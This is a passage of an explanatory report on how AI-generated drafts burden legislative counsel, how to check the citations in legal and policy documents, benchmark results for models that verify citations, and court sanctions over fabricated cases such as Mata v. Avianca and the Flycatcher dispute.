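Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) contains the claim that the office spends more time fixing an AI draft than it would need to write the bill from scratch. This claim spread especially widely, but it came from one anonymous person. The passage reproduced in Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026) describes that person as someone who "has advised office staff on the technology", so not necessarily a lawyer who repairs bills. The Next Web's summary states the claim as a fact about the office, and Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes it to Politico's "sources".

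There is better support for the weaker claim that AI text adds to the office's work. Eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office told Politico that the volume of AI text forces its lawyers to spend significantly more time reviewing and rewriting. In written testimony from March 2026, quoted by The Next Web, Burke said that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a human or a computer produced it. Nobody seems to have published timings. The office could collect them by logging its hours on similar requests that arrive either as plain instructions or as AI drafts.

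Still, repairing a draft could take longer than writing one from an instruction. A lawyer who receives twelve pages instead of an instruction must first work out which parts the client wants, and the client may be little help. Engadget relays a complaint that staff who draft with AI aren't forced to "learn the issue as deeply". If counsel asks why clause 3 requires an auditor's certificate, a staffer who pasted the clause in may have no reason to give, whereas one who wrote it would have had some reason, good or bad. By then the member may have seen the certificate in the draft and described it to clinic owners as a safeguard, in which case counsel can't quietly drop it.

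If this is right, the most useful thing an office could send counsel with an AI draft is the request that produced it. Counsel could then answer the request and use the draft as a list of suggestions.

### How much time the lawyers have

During the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), the House office prepared 30,494 bills, while members introduced 10,564. Most of its drafting therefore never reaches the public, and neither do the mistakes it fixes, which is one reason nobody can calculate the office's recall. It also prepared 21,484 amendments. With the 68 attorneys it had in 2024, that comes to about 760 texts per attorney over two years, or three every two working days. The average is crude, since an amendment may be one line long and a bill a hundred pages, but at that rate attorneys have little time for an unhurried second reading.

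This load was already growing before ChatGPT's release. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress and 9,709 in the 117th, which ended just weeks after the release. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) also describes the AI drafts as a recent part of a much older decline.

Politico's more recent figure, a 72% rise in requests to the office from 3,271 to 5,623, compares only the first 60 days of the present Congress with the same days of the previous one. The Next Web found in Burke's later testimony that requests over 13 months rose 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. In the eleven months after the first 60 days, requests were therefore about 6% lower than in the previous Congress (17,616 against 18,708). These figures are no evidence that AI has multiplied the number of requests, but it may still have multiplied the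 work, because a two-line idea and a 40-page chatbot draft each count as one request.

The office has hired many lawyers to keep up, and has become less experienced as a result.

| | 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 47 | 73 |
| Average experience | 15.5 years | 12.1 years |
| Attorneys with 30 years of service or more | 19% | 9% |
| Attorneys with less than 10 years | 40% | 56% |

By March 2026 the office had 78 attorneys, 58% of whom had served less than ten years, according to The Next Web. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the people who know a field of law best must both draft in it and teach newcomers. To ease this, the office was hiring four former employees, who needed no training, among its eleven new attorneys in fiscal 2025. Inexperience matters particularly for AI drafts, because a junior lawyer can look up whether a cited section exists, but it takes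 someone who has seen earlier credits go wrong to recognize that a smoothly worded credit should have been a grant.

### Text that skips legal review

Burke's 2025 testimony says that the office has set up its first "formatting only" track, on which clients who already have a text can ask for it to be put into the proper form without legal review. He reasons, sensibly, that not every client wants a full review and that the time saved goes to those who do. But a bill from this track has the same numbering and typeface as any other, so readers can no longer tell from its appearance that a House lawyer has considered what it means.

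Members can also bypass the office. The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian summary of Politico's article, reports a warning that delays may lead members to introduce AI-written bills directly. Both routes weaken a protection described by Cross and Gluck (2020), who argue that Congress's nonpartisan staff institutions shield lawmaking from encroachment by the executive and interest groups. If a lobbyist's chatbot writes a bill and the office only formats it, the bill may not have been read closely by anyone without a stake in the outcome.

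Late changes are a problem even for bills that got a full review. The House Armed Services Committee approved its 2025 defence bill at 1,008 pages. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338 of them, and the version it passed ran to 1,484 pages, about a third of which was new. Counsel may have drafted each amendment well, but somebody would also have to check them against one another.

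Lawyers who review a draft mostly leave its policy alone, as they should. But when a model has made the policy choices, the lawyers are deferring to decisions that no politician made. In Porto Alegre, ChatGPT added an exception for negligence, and the drafters could reasonably assume that the councillor wanted it.

### AI on the reviewers' side

Legislative counsel might reasonably want to draft with AI if staff and lobbyists can. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the House's comparison software, complained to Politico of "a complete incongruency" because counsel can't use the commercial tools that members and interest groups have. The gap may be narrowing, since The Next Web reports that a group within the counsel's office is evaluating Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

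In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson, who works for the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, asks Congress for $50,000 so that the office can try at least two AI platforms side by side. The staff who do the substantive work would lead the trial. One reason Wilson gives is that the House often takes more than a year to authorise a new tool, and by then the model inside it is old.

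Karen Donfried, director of the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee in June 2026 that the service had tested six models over two years on summaries of about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. The article doesn't name the models, and those from the start of the trial are certainly far behind today's. The figure also measures readiness for publication, so a summary with one bad sentence may count as a failure along with a useless one. Even so, the result is discouraging, because summarising a bill looks easier than reviewing it. Everything that belongs in the summary is in the bill's text, whereas a reviewer of the clinics bill has to notice that the text omits Washington.

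The head of the Library of Congress had said that its research service cannot risk a single hallucination. Wilson objects to this standard, arguing that no AI system can meet a threshold of "100 percent accuracy or nothing". The Library has a point about published summaries, because readers will rely on them. A tool that only helps counsel look for mistakes can be much less accurate and still be useful, as long as overworked lawyers keep reading the clauses it didn't flag.

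A bill's authors can also use such tools. Townhall describes the Byrd Bot, which the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, developed for budget bills. The Byrd Rule lets senators strip "extraneous" provisions from these bills. The bot tests a text against the rule and suggests changes. This keeps members from losing provisions at the last minute, but it also lets them reword a provision until it looks budgetary enough to survive. The Senate's own reviewers then see only the version that passed the test.

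### What scrutiny committees look for

Legislative counsel work in confidence for the person who wants the bill. Scrutiny committees read the published text for the legislature and state their objections publicly, on grounds they have announced in advance.

The UK's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments can report a regulation on the grounds below, which are set out in its standing order. It does not consider policy. In the examples, the specimen bill has become a British Act and a minister has made regulations under it.

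| Ground for reporting a regulation | Example |
|---|---|
| It imposes a charge or requires a payment to a public authority | Clinics must pay a fee with each annual report |
| The parent Act protects it from challenge in the courts | The Act forbids judges to review the clinic regulations |
| It applies to the past without express authority | New audit rules cover last year's reports |
| The department delayed its publication, or a required notice to Parliament, without good reason | Parliament receives the text weeks late |
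| The minister may lack the power to make it, or has used the power in an unusual or unexpected way | A power over report forms becomes a cap on doctors' pay |
| Its form or meaning needs explaining | Nobody can tell which clinics a paragraph covers |
| Its drafting appears defective | It refers to paragraph (4) of a rule with three paragraphs |

The committee may also report a regulation on any other ground that doesn't concern its merits or policy. Before reporting, it must give the department a chance to explain. The department may then show that the text works, or admit the mistake and promise to correct it. The committee can't amend or annul a regulation itself. Its report draws the special attention of both Houses to the regulation, which may already be in force.

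Two of these grounds cover errors that models make when drafting. A draft with inconsistent paragraph numbers is clearly defective, and a draft based on what such regulations usually contain, rather than on what the particular Act permits, will sometimes exceed the minister's powers. No ground covers a regulation that is lawful and well drafted but relies on a model's error about what the public's comments said.

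In the House of Lords, the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee works one step earlier, on bills. It examines whether a bill delegates legislative power inappropriately and whether Parliament would have enough control over how ministers use that power. For government bills, the department submits a memorandum justifying each power. This is useful for checking AI-drafted text because someone has to give a reason for every power in the bill, including any that a model added unasked. Clause 5 of the specimen bill would need a very strong justification because it lets the Secretary rewrite the Act by regulation.

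Australia's Senate committee for the scrutiny of bills has a wider remit. Under the Senate's standing orders it reports provisions that

- trespass unduly on personal rights and liberties,
- make rights or obligations depend unduly on administrative powers that the bill doesn't define well enough,
- make them depend unduly on decisions that nobody can review,
- delegate legislative power inappropriately, or
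- leave the use of such power without enough parliamentary scrutiny.

The committee can write to the responsible minister for an explanation and publish its concerns for senators to use in debate. Clause 2 of the specimen bill should interest it. Every clinic "receives" the credit, but the bill doesn't name the official who decides whether a facility is a clinic, set out how to decide, or provide an appeal for rejected owners. Models and hurried people are both prone to leaving such gaps, because a clause that announces a benefit reads as complete even without the provisions needed to carry it out.

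A committee that looks for defective drafting could object to the definition of "State" as long as the bill doesn't use the term. Once clause 4 refers to "an agency of a State", the definition has a purpose and a clear meaning, and it delegates no power to anyone, so it could get through all three committees. A child whom Washington's health department sends to a small clinic would still fall outside the credit unless somebody had asked the sponsor whether that was intended.

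## Checking citations, quotations and cited studies

Clause 1 of the specimen bill takes its definition of "employee" from section 12 of the Employment Act, which the legislature has repealed. Readers will find this error only if they look up section 12.

Looking up citations is tedious, so people skip it. A bill mostly cites statutes, but its accompanying memo, a compliance analysis or the preamble to a regulation may also cite court decisions, official reports and scientific studies.

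### Six questions in order

A single citation contains several claims, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a study from Princeton University, breaks down the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Aves and Shah are the parties. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, a set of printed court decisions. The pincite, the specific page being cited, is 767, and the parentheses give the court and the year.

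A reviewer can ask six questions about each source, starting with the easiest to answer, because a "no" to an early question often makes the later ones pointless. Five of them correspond to the error types that Liu and colleagues identified in real court filings.

| Question | Error type | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Non-existent citation | Database lookup |
| Is it the source that the draft names? | Case name mismatch | Database lookup |
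| Is it still in force? | None of the five | A current database that records repeals and reversals |
| Does the pincite match? | Incorrect pincite | Full text with page numbers |
| Is the quotation exact? | Verbatim misquote | Full text |
| Does the source support the claim? | Content misrepresentation | Full text and a reader's judgement |

To answer the first question, whether a cited authority exists, the checker should search the legal database itself. A web search can mislead because judges name invented cases in the decisions that expose them, so a search for the name will find those decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases have had to choose a way to represent these invented authorities. Asking a chatbot attached to a database is also no substitute for searching it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues,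 which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. Those tools are now old, but reading a chatbot's account of a record is still not the same as finding the record.

The second question catches references that lead to a real source, but the wrong one. In the Princeton study, a model cited "995 F.2d 348" as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A reviewer who confirmed only that the page existed would have missed the error.

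Next, the reviewer checks whether the source is still good law. Legislatures repeal statutes and higher courts reverse decisions, sometimes only in part. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) tested whether models can format citations correctly when given all the necessary information. In one test case, the Florida Supreme Court had reversed a decision "on other grounds", but a model wrote only that the court had reversed it. A lawyer who read the shorter version would probably stop relying on a point that the higher court had not overturned.

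The reviewer needs the text of the source to check both the pincite and the quotation. An ordinary text search is the best tool for quotations because it checks every one equally closely and matches only the exact words. It will raise false alarms where the author has used brackets or an ellipsis properly, or where the source is a poor scan, but a person can clear those quickly.

The last question, whether the source supports the claim, takes the most time to answer. In a 2025 Pennsylvania lawsuit, a lawyer claimed in a brief that the court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had emphasised a plaintiff's duty to show the precise content of a defamatory statement. The case exists and the citation leads to it, but according to Liu and colleagues, the decision doesn't discuss that point, and the only way to discover this was to read it.

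All six questions apply only to references already in the document. A reviewer can't use them to find a statute that the drafter should have cited or a study that found the opposite, so a draft can pass all six and still give a lopsided account of the evidence.

### Section 12 of the Employment Act

A careless checker might clear the specimen bill, because the Employment Act exists and once had a section 12 that defined "employee". Older documents, including many that a language model would have learned from, cite that section correctly. A checker would find the problem only by asking the third question.

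Suppose the old section 12 counted every person on the payroll as one employee, and the legislature replaced it with section 30, which counts a half-time worker as half an employee. A clinic with 35 full-time and 20 half-time workers has 55 employees under the old definition and 45 under the new one. The bill limits the credit to facilities with fewer than 50 employees, so the clinic could receive the $20,000 a year only under the new definition.

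The reviewer can establish that the reference is no longer valid and identify the likely replacement, but the sponsor has to choose it. Changing "12" to "30" may well be what the sponsor wants, but it also includes clinics with many part-time workers and so raises the cost of the bill. The person who estimated the cost may have used the old definition.

Another option is to copy a definition into the bill, so that the bill no longer depends on the Employment Act. This prevents the same problem from recurring, but the tax credit and employment law may then define the same word differently. A clinic would then have to count its staff twice.

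Pincites are easier to check for statutes than for court decisions. Statutes are cited by section and paragraph numbers, which are part of the text, whereas the official page numbers of American court decisions come from commercial publishers and are often missing from free databases. Identifying the right version of a statute is harder. A reviewer needs the version of the Employment Act that will be in force when the bill takes effect, which may differ from today's if the legislature has already passed an amendment.

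### How many errors a checking tool finds

Liu and colleagues measured how well language models can do these checks by planting errors and counting how many the models found. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. They planted errors in half of the excerpts by changing a page number, swapping one case's name for another's, replacing a word or two in a quotation with synonyms, or misstating what a court had decided.

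They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, taken from an earlier dataset, and checked them by hand. Only 42 were right. The resulting 1,300 entries contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

The researchers ran their tests on 390 of the entries. The main system gave a model up to 30 steps per excerpt to search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. The model kept a running record of every citation, quotation and claim, marking each as correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with similar access.

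With search tools, GPT-5 found 82.8% of the planted errors, compared with 63.1% without them. Its precision was 47.6%, so it raised about eleven false alarms for every ten real errors it found. Opus 4.8 found 62.8% of the errors with a precision of 76.1%, or about three false alarms for every ten real errors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

The results differ greatly between types of error. The researchers have published two sets of figures for GPT-5. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, gives the lower pincite figure, and the paper's introduction repeats it. The detailed table in the revised paper gives a much higher pincite figure.

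| Share of planted errors found | GPT-5, blog post | GPT-5, revised paper's table | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Verbatim misquote | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The revised pincite figure has a margin of error of plus or minus 16 percentage points, so the size of this large improvement is uncertain. GPT-5 does worst on pincites in both sets of figures.

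The perfect score for non-existent citations deserves some suspicion because the researchers made sure these citations were false by using names of case reporters that don't exist. A model that can recognize the real series can reject "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" without looking anything up. The citations that drafting models invent are often more plausible, with a real series and a believable volume number. If such a citation leads to another real case, it becomes a name mismatch, which GPT-5 also handled very well. If it matches no case in the database, the checker has to decide whether the case is fake or merely missing from the database.

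That decision often causes false alarms. About 10% of the genuine citations in the collected briefs had no match on CourtListener. In the test, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about a quarter of such citations, and one weaker model flagged 65.9%. Opus 4.8 flagged 10.9%, apparently because it searched for the content of a court ruling when it couldn't find the number. This is sensible, but it doesn't check whether the number is correct.

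A reviewer can use the recall figures to estimate what remains after a check. If a memo misrepresents 10 sources and the tool finds 84% of such errors, it misses 1.6 on average. The average sounds reassuring, but the chance that it finds all ten is only

$$0.84^{10} \approx 17\%$$

if each error is equally hard to find and the misses are independent. With 10 wrong pincites, the blog post's figure leaves about 8 and the revised table's leaves about 5. A person still has to read the pages that matter.

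Precision would probably be lower on a carefully written document. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error, and where errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

Length is another difficulty. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 36.7% of the excerpts, often after repeating failed searches, even though the median excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. An office checking a document that long should have a program extract the references and give them to the model one at a time, so that none are missed when the model loses track of what it has checked.

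The tools also found mistakes that the researchers hadn't planted in more than ten of the original briefs' citations. These were human errors, such as volume 216 for volume 276 and "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all". A wrong citation is therefore poor evidence that AI wrote a text, and human drafts are worth checking with these tools too.

### The right case on the wrong page

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor pincite results to limited access to page numbers, which the free databases often lack. If that were the whole explanation, a model given the right page should do well.

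In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models could identify if a cited source supports the passage citing it. Each model received a passage with one citation marked, together with the text of the cited page. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. In the easy version, Verma replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document. In the hard version, Verma kept the same case but changed the page to one that probably dealt with another issue.

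Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They usually missed a wrong page because it discussed the same topic as the claim. For example, a page on a person's right to a hearing looks relevant to a claim about the right to notice, but it may not mention notice.

Better access to databases would therefore help but wouldn't solve the problem. More reasoning helped somewhat, but GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% of those in briefs. Explicitly telling the models to look for support on the cited page raised recall by 7 to 36 percentage points but also produced more false alarms.

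The models differ greatly in this trade-off. Applying the rates for court opinions to a document with 100 pincites, 10 of which give the wrong page, illustrates the difference.

| Model | Wrong pages found | Correct pincites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 of 10 | 3.7 of 90 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 6.0 of 10 | 11.8 of 90 |
| GPT-4o | 6.1 of 10 | 31.4 of 90 |

GPT-4o has the highest recall on this test, but mainly because it flags so much. A reviewer with a week might accept 12 false alarms to find six errors, while one with only an hour might prefer Opus 4.6 and personally read the most important sources. All three models have stronger successors, and nobody has published the successors' results on this test.

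Some of the answers counted as failures may be correct. Three legal analysts judged a sample of the examples without seeing the expected answers, and agreed with those answers 84% to 88% of the time. A court sometimes makes the same point on two pages, so a model can be marked wrong for accepting a page that does support the point.

Neither this test nor the Princeton one includes statutes or regulations. Their recall figures are a reasonable warning for anyone checking a legal memo, but applying them to a bill that refers mainly to other Acts is an extrapolation. A similar test for legislation would be fairly easy to build from past bills by swapping section numbers and changing some references to cite repealed provisions.

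### Errors that formatting adds

A reference can become wrong after someone has checked it. Dahl and Martínez describe a lawyer at Latham & Watkins who had found her source, gave a chatbot its correct title, year and link, and asked only for a properly formatted citation. The chatbot returned a citation with the wrong title and authors, which she filed with the court.

To see how common such failures are, Dahl and Martínez gave six current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, complete and accurate information about 914 sources. They asked the models to turn it into citations that followed the *Bluebook*, the standard American manual of legal citation, which has more than 500 pages of rules. On average, the models got 42.6% of the citations exactly right. Opus 5 did best, at 51.3%.

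The newer models format only some kinds of statute citations worse than case citations, although an earlier version of this research is reputed to show that models format statutes worse than cases. The newer models correctly formatted 52.7% of basic case citations and 60.2% of citations to printed federal statutes. They did worse on printed state statutes (46.6%) and on administrative materials such as regulations (39.3%). They correctly formatted only 6.6% of citations to statutes in electronic databases, where the citation must also show how current the database is.

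Under the strict scoring, one word in the wrong typeface made an answer a failure, though most readers could still have found the source from many of the "wrong" answers. Bills also follow their own legislature's style, not the *Bluebook*. Still, the typical mistake was larger than a misplaced comma, since even Opus 5's wrong answers needed about 21 single-character changes on average. In one case a model invented a volume and page number for a decision that no reporter had published.

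Giving the models the rules helped only a little, raising accuracy to 63.1%. Dahl and Martínez reached 85.5% by splitting the work. A model picked out the parts of the citation, such as the title and date, and an ordinary program arranged them according to fixed rules. A drafting office could split the work the same way for its own citation style. Either way, it should run the lookups after formatting, on the text it intends to publish.

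### How often invented citations reach a court

To estimate how many bad citations a drafting model will produce, Liu and colleagues collected court filings in which AI had invented sources and worked out prompts that might have produced them. They gave 92 such prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and got more than 8,000 citations in total.

The early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of case citations wrong, while the best GPT-4o model of 2024 got only 1.23% wrong. The rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures count cases that don't exist and names that don't match, but not misrepresentations, so the true error rates are higher. At GPT-5.1's rate, a memo with 30 citations would contain about two such errors on average. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

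Some of these citations end up before judges. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He says it covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. According to Vaquill, a legal technology company, the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

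People disagree about whether the problem is still accelerating. The arguments that it is date mostly from late 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the list had grown from 149 cases in June to 690 in mid-December. The article argued that better detection was unlikely to explain the growth, because it should also have turned up many more cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) noted that courts had written about 90% of the decisions on the list in 2025.

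Charlotin himself thinks the cases have plateaued. Later counts fit this view quite well if "plateau" refers to the number of new cases rather than the total. The list grew by about 2.8 cases a day between June and December 2025. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, which means about 5.0 new cases a day since December. The rate was again about 5.0 a day from June to October 2026. Both sides can therefore be right about different periods. Liu and colleagues' chart of steadily growing cases doesn't settle the matter, because it shows a running total, which keeps rising even when the number of new cases a day is flat.

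These rates are based on when Charlotin added the cases, which may be long after the courts decided them. They also depend on how often judges write about fake citations, which may fall as the novelty wears off or rise as sanctions on lawyers increase. The list also can't include invented cases that nobody detected.

The opposing side in a court case has a strong motive to find mistakes in a filing, because exposing them can win the case. Government reports and bills' supporting memos often have no such reader before publication. Nobody keeps a comparable count of mistakes in these documents, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

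### Studies cited for official policy

The six questions apply to a scientific study with small changes. A reviewer asks whether the article exists, whether the named journal published it, and whether the journal has since retracted it. The reviewer then checks the page and the quotation. The sixth question, whether the source supports the draft's claim, is harder to answer for a study than for a court decision, because a study can support a narrow claim but not the broad one in the draft. If the specimen bill's sponsor cites a study in which tax relief kept dental practices open in one state, the reviewer should ask what that shows about clinics elsewhere.

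The best-known failures involve sources that do not exist. South Africa withdrew a national policy on AI after it emerged that at least 6 of the document's 67 sources did not exist. Checking whether each source existed would have exposed them and, at three minutes per source, would have taken a little over three hours.

Even a spot check would probably have been enough to raise the alarm. If 6 of 67 sources are fake and a reviewer picks 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is

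$$1 - \frac{\binom{61}{10}}{\binom{67}{10}} \approx 64\%$$

With 20 sources, the chance of finding at least one fake is 89%. A spot check is therefore a good way to detect a serious problem in a document, but not a reliable way to show that the document is sound. Even with six fakes on the list, a reviewer who checks 10 sources has a 36% chance of finding none.

Expert advice needs checking even when it is paid for. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent research and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government department said that the corrected report's recommendations were unchanged. If a recommendation stays the same after the evidence cited for it is removed, either other evidence supports it or the authors reached it before they looked for sources.

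ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has also published reports whose references contained dead links. A dead link is weaker evidence that a source was made up than a missing article is, because websites often move their pages. A reviewer should search for the title and look for an archived copy before concluding that the source never existed.

### The ruling against the US health department

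In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required applicants to promote abstinence and "body literacy", which the department defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. Two counties and two nonprofit organisations sued. On 19 August, in *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred the department from carrying out the new policy while the case continues. He did not order it to restore the grants it had already cancelled.

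The notices cited seven articles. According to a declaration the plaintiffs filed, five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be wholly invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles published in different journals. In the Princeton study's terms, the first two would be non-existent sources and the other three would be mismatches.

The judge wrote that some of the cited studies appeared not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, and he called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not give the studies' titles when discussing them, and he did not find that the department had used AI. The department had not answered the plaintiffs' evidence at this early stage, and the judge warned that his conclusions were tentative.

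The fake studies played only a small part in the decision. Cooper held, on three grounds, that the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision that is unreasonable or not reasonably explained. The department's demands were too vague to follow, since it never explained what it meant by "normalizing" sexual activity. Parts of the policy ran against the evidence, ignored important aspects of the problem or pursued aims that Congress had not set. The department had also abandoned its earlier approach without acknowledging or explaining the change.

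The judge mentioned the missing articles briefly under the second ground, when discussing body literacy, one of several requirements he criticised. He had other reasons to doubt that requirement. The department itself had noted a "near absence" of educational standards for body literacy. Yet by law, three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective. The remaining quarter is meant for new ideas, and the department did not explain why everyone who applied for it had to adopt the same one.

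Seven genuine articles in favour of body literacy would have weakened this part of the ruling, and a citation check would have spared the department an embarrassment. But the judge would very probably have blocked the notices anyway, because the terms were vague and the department had not explained its change of policy.

The department also can't easily repair the notices in court. At the hearing, its lawyer tried to soften the policy by saying that not all the teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper gave this no weight, because a court may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision. By the same rule, the department couldn't defend the June notices with seven real studies it found in September.

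## Court orders and professional rules that require verification

Courts have the most experience requiring people to check AI-written text. Judges mostly apply lawyers' existing duties. Some also require a certificate or disclosure with each filing, and a few states have adopted new statutes or court rules.

### Duties that predate AI

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper in a US federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer must first make a reasonable inquiry. The rule predates language models and doesn't mention them, but it applies to fake cases they generate because those cases are not existing law.

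Judge Kevin Castel of New York applied Rule 11 this way in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. The lawyer Alexander Paykin (2026) recounts in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* that an injury lawyer asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and filed six that did not exist. When neither the court nor the other side could find them, he filed copies of the decisions, which were also fabricated. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered letters to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Seven months later, in *Park v. Kim*, a federal appeals court said that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on.

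An opponent can ask for sanctions under Rule 11, but the lawyer who filed the paper can avoid them by promptly withdrawing or correcting it. A judge can also act without a request, by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", meaning to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. In that case, federal judges in New York must find bad faith before they impose sanctions. A lawyer who suspects that a citation is false and avoids checking it can be found to have acted in bad faith.

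Professional bodies have interpreted their own rules the same way. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) gives ethics guidance to lawyers who use AI. Paykin reads it, together with older rules on competence, as requiring lawyers to understand their AI tools, including their tendency to invent sources.

English courts also rely on existing duties. In *Ayinde* (2025), two judges dealt with a pair of cases involving fabricated citations and, according to Paykin, declined to impose a general duty to disclose AI use. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* that the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal decided its first case about AI use in legal proceedings in August 2026. The lawyer, Kumar, had cited non-existent cases and used AI again after the first errors came to light. Nobody accused him of dishonesty, but the tribunal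 struck him off the register of foreign lawyers. He also had an unrelated criminal conviction, but the tribunal said the AI errors alone would have led to the same result.

### How Affable Avenue lost its case

In June 2025 Steven Feldman asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark lawsuit by the toy company Flycatcher against his client, Affable Avenue. Judge Katherine Polk Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that two days later Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of errors in the filing. At least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman quoted.

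MacMull gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief, and then another. Feldman asked MacMull to check the corrected version and falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull then reported him.

Feldman's written explanation to Judge Failla attributed a quotation to *Mata* that does not appear in that decision. Failla found the words in an online article about it. In August, Feldman submitted another brief, which relied on a non-existent case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* He had meant a different *Himmelstein* case, which he and others had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

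Failla questioned Feldman under oath, and he said that he had found cases through Google and then used AI to review the first brief three times. He ran some of its arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, put the brief through the citation checker Paxton AI, and finally ran it through AI again. He never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. A bar association library offered access to Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, but he said he hadn't had time to go.

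Three reviews sound thorough. If each one independently caught 80% of invented cases, the share that slipped past all of them would be

$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%$$

and 14 survivors would imply about 1,750 inventions in a brief that cited 60 cases. So the reviews can't have worked as independent checks of whether each case existed. Feldman had in fact told MacMull that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations. He also suggested that the automated check had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him, but this would have been a poor defence anyway, since software that can change a citation creates a need for another check.

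Failla held that, even by his own account, Feldman had broken Rule 11 by citing cases without reading them. She considered a lighter penalty but decided against it because he kept filing false citations after warnings. On 5 February 2026 she entered default judgment against his client, Affable, which therefore lost the case because of his conduct. She left the amount of damages to be decided later.

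In October she ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review (2026). She had reduced the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman, who practises alone, had limited means. She described MacMull's investigation as a service to the court. The award gives other lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations, though they have to do the work before they know whether they will be paid.

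### The Delaware correction

Feldman worked alone and couldn't easily use the best databases. Richard Rollo, by contrast, chaired the AI subcommittee of Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm with paralegals, junior lawyers and a written AI policy. In January 2026 he signed a brief in a dispute over advance payment of legal fees. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Markus Brinsa, 2026), Rollo had drafted and condensed arguments with Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that he was testing and the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

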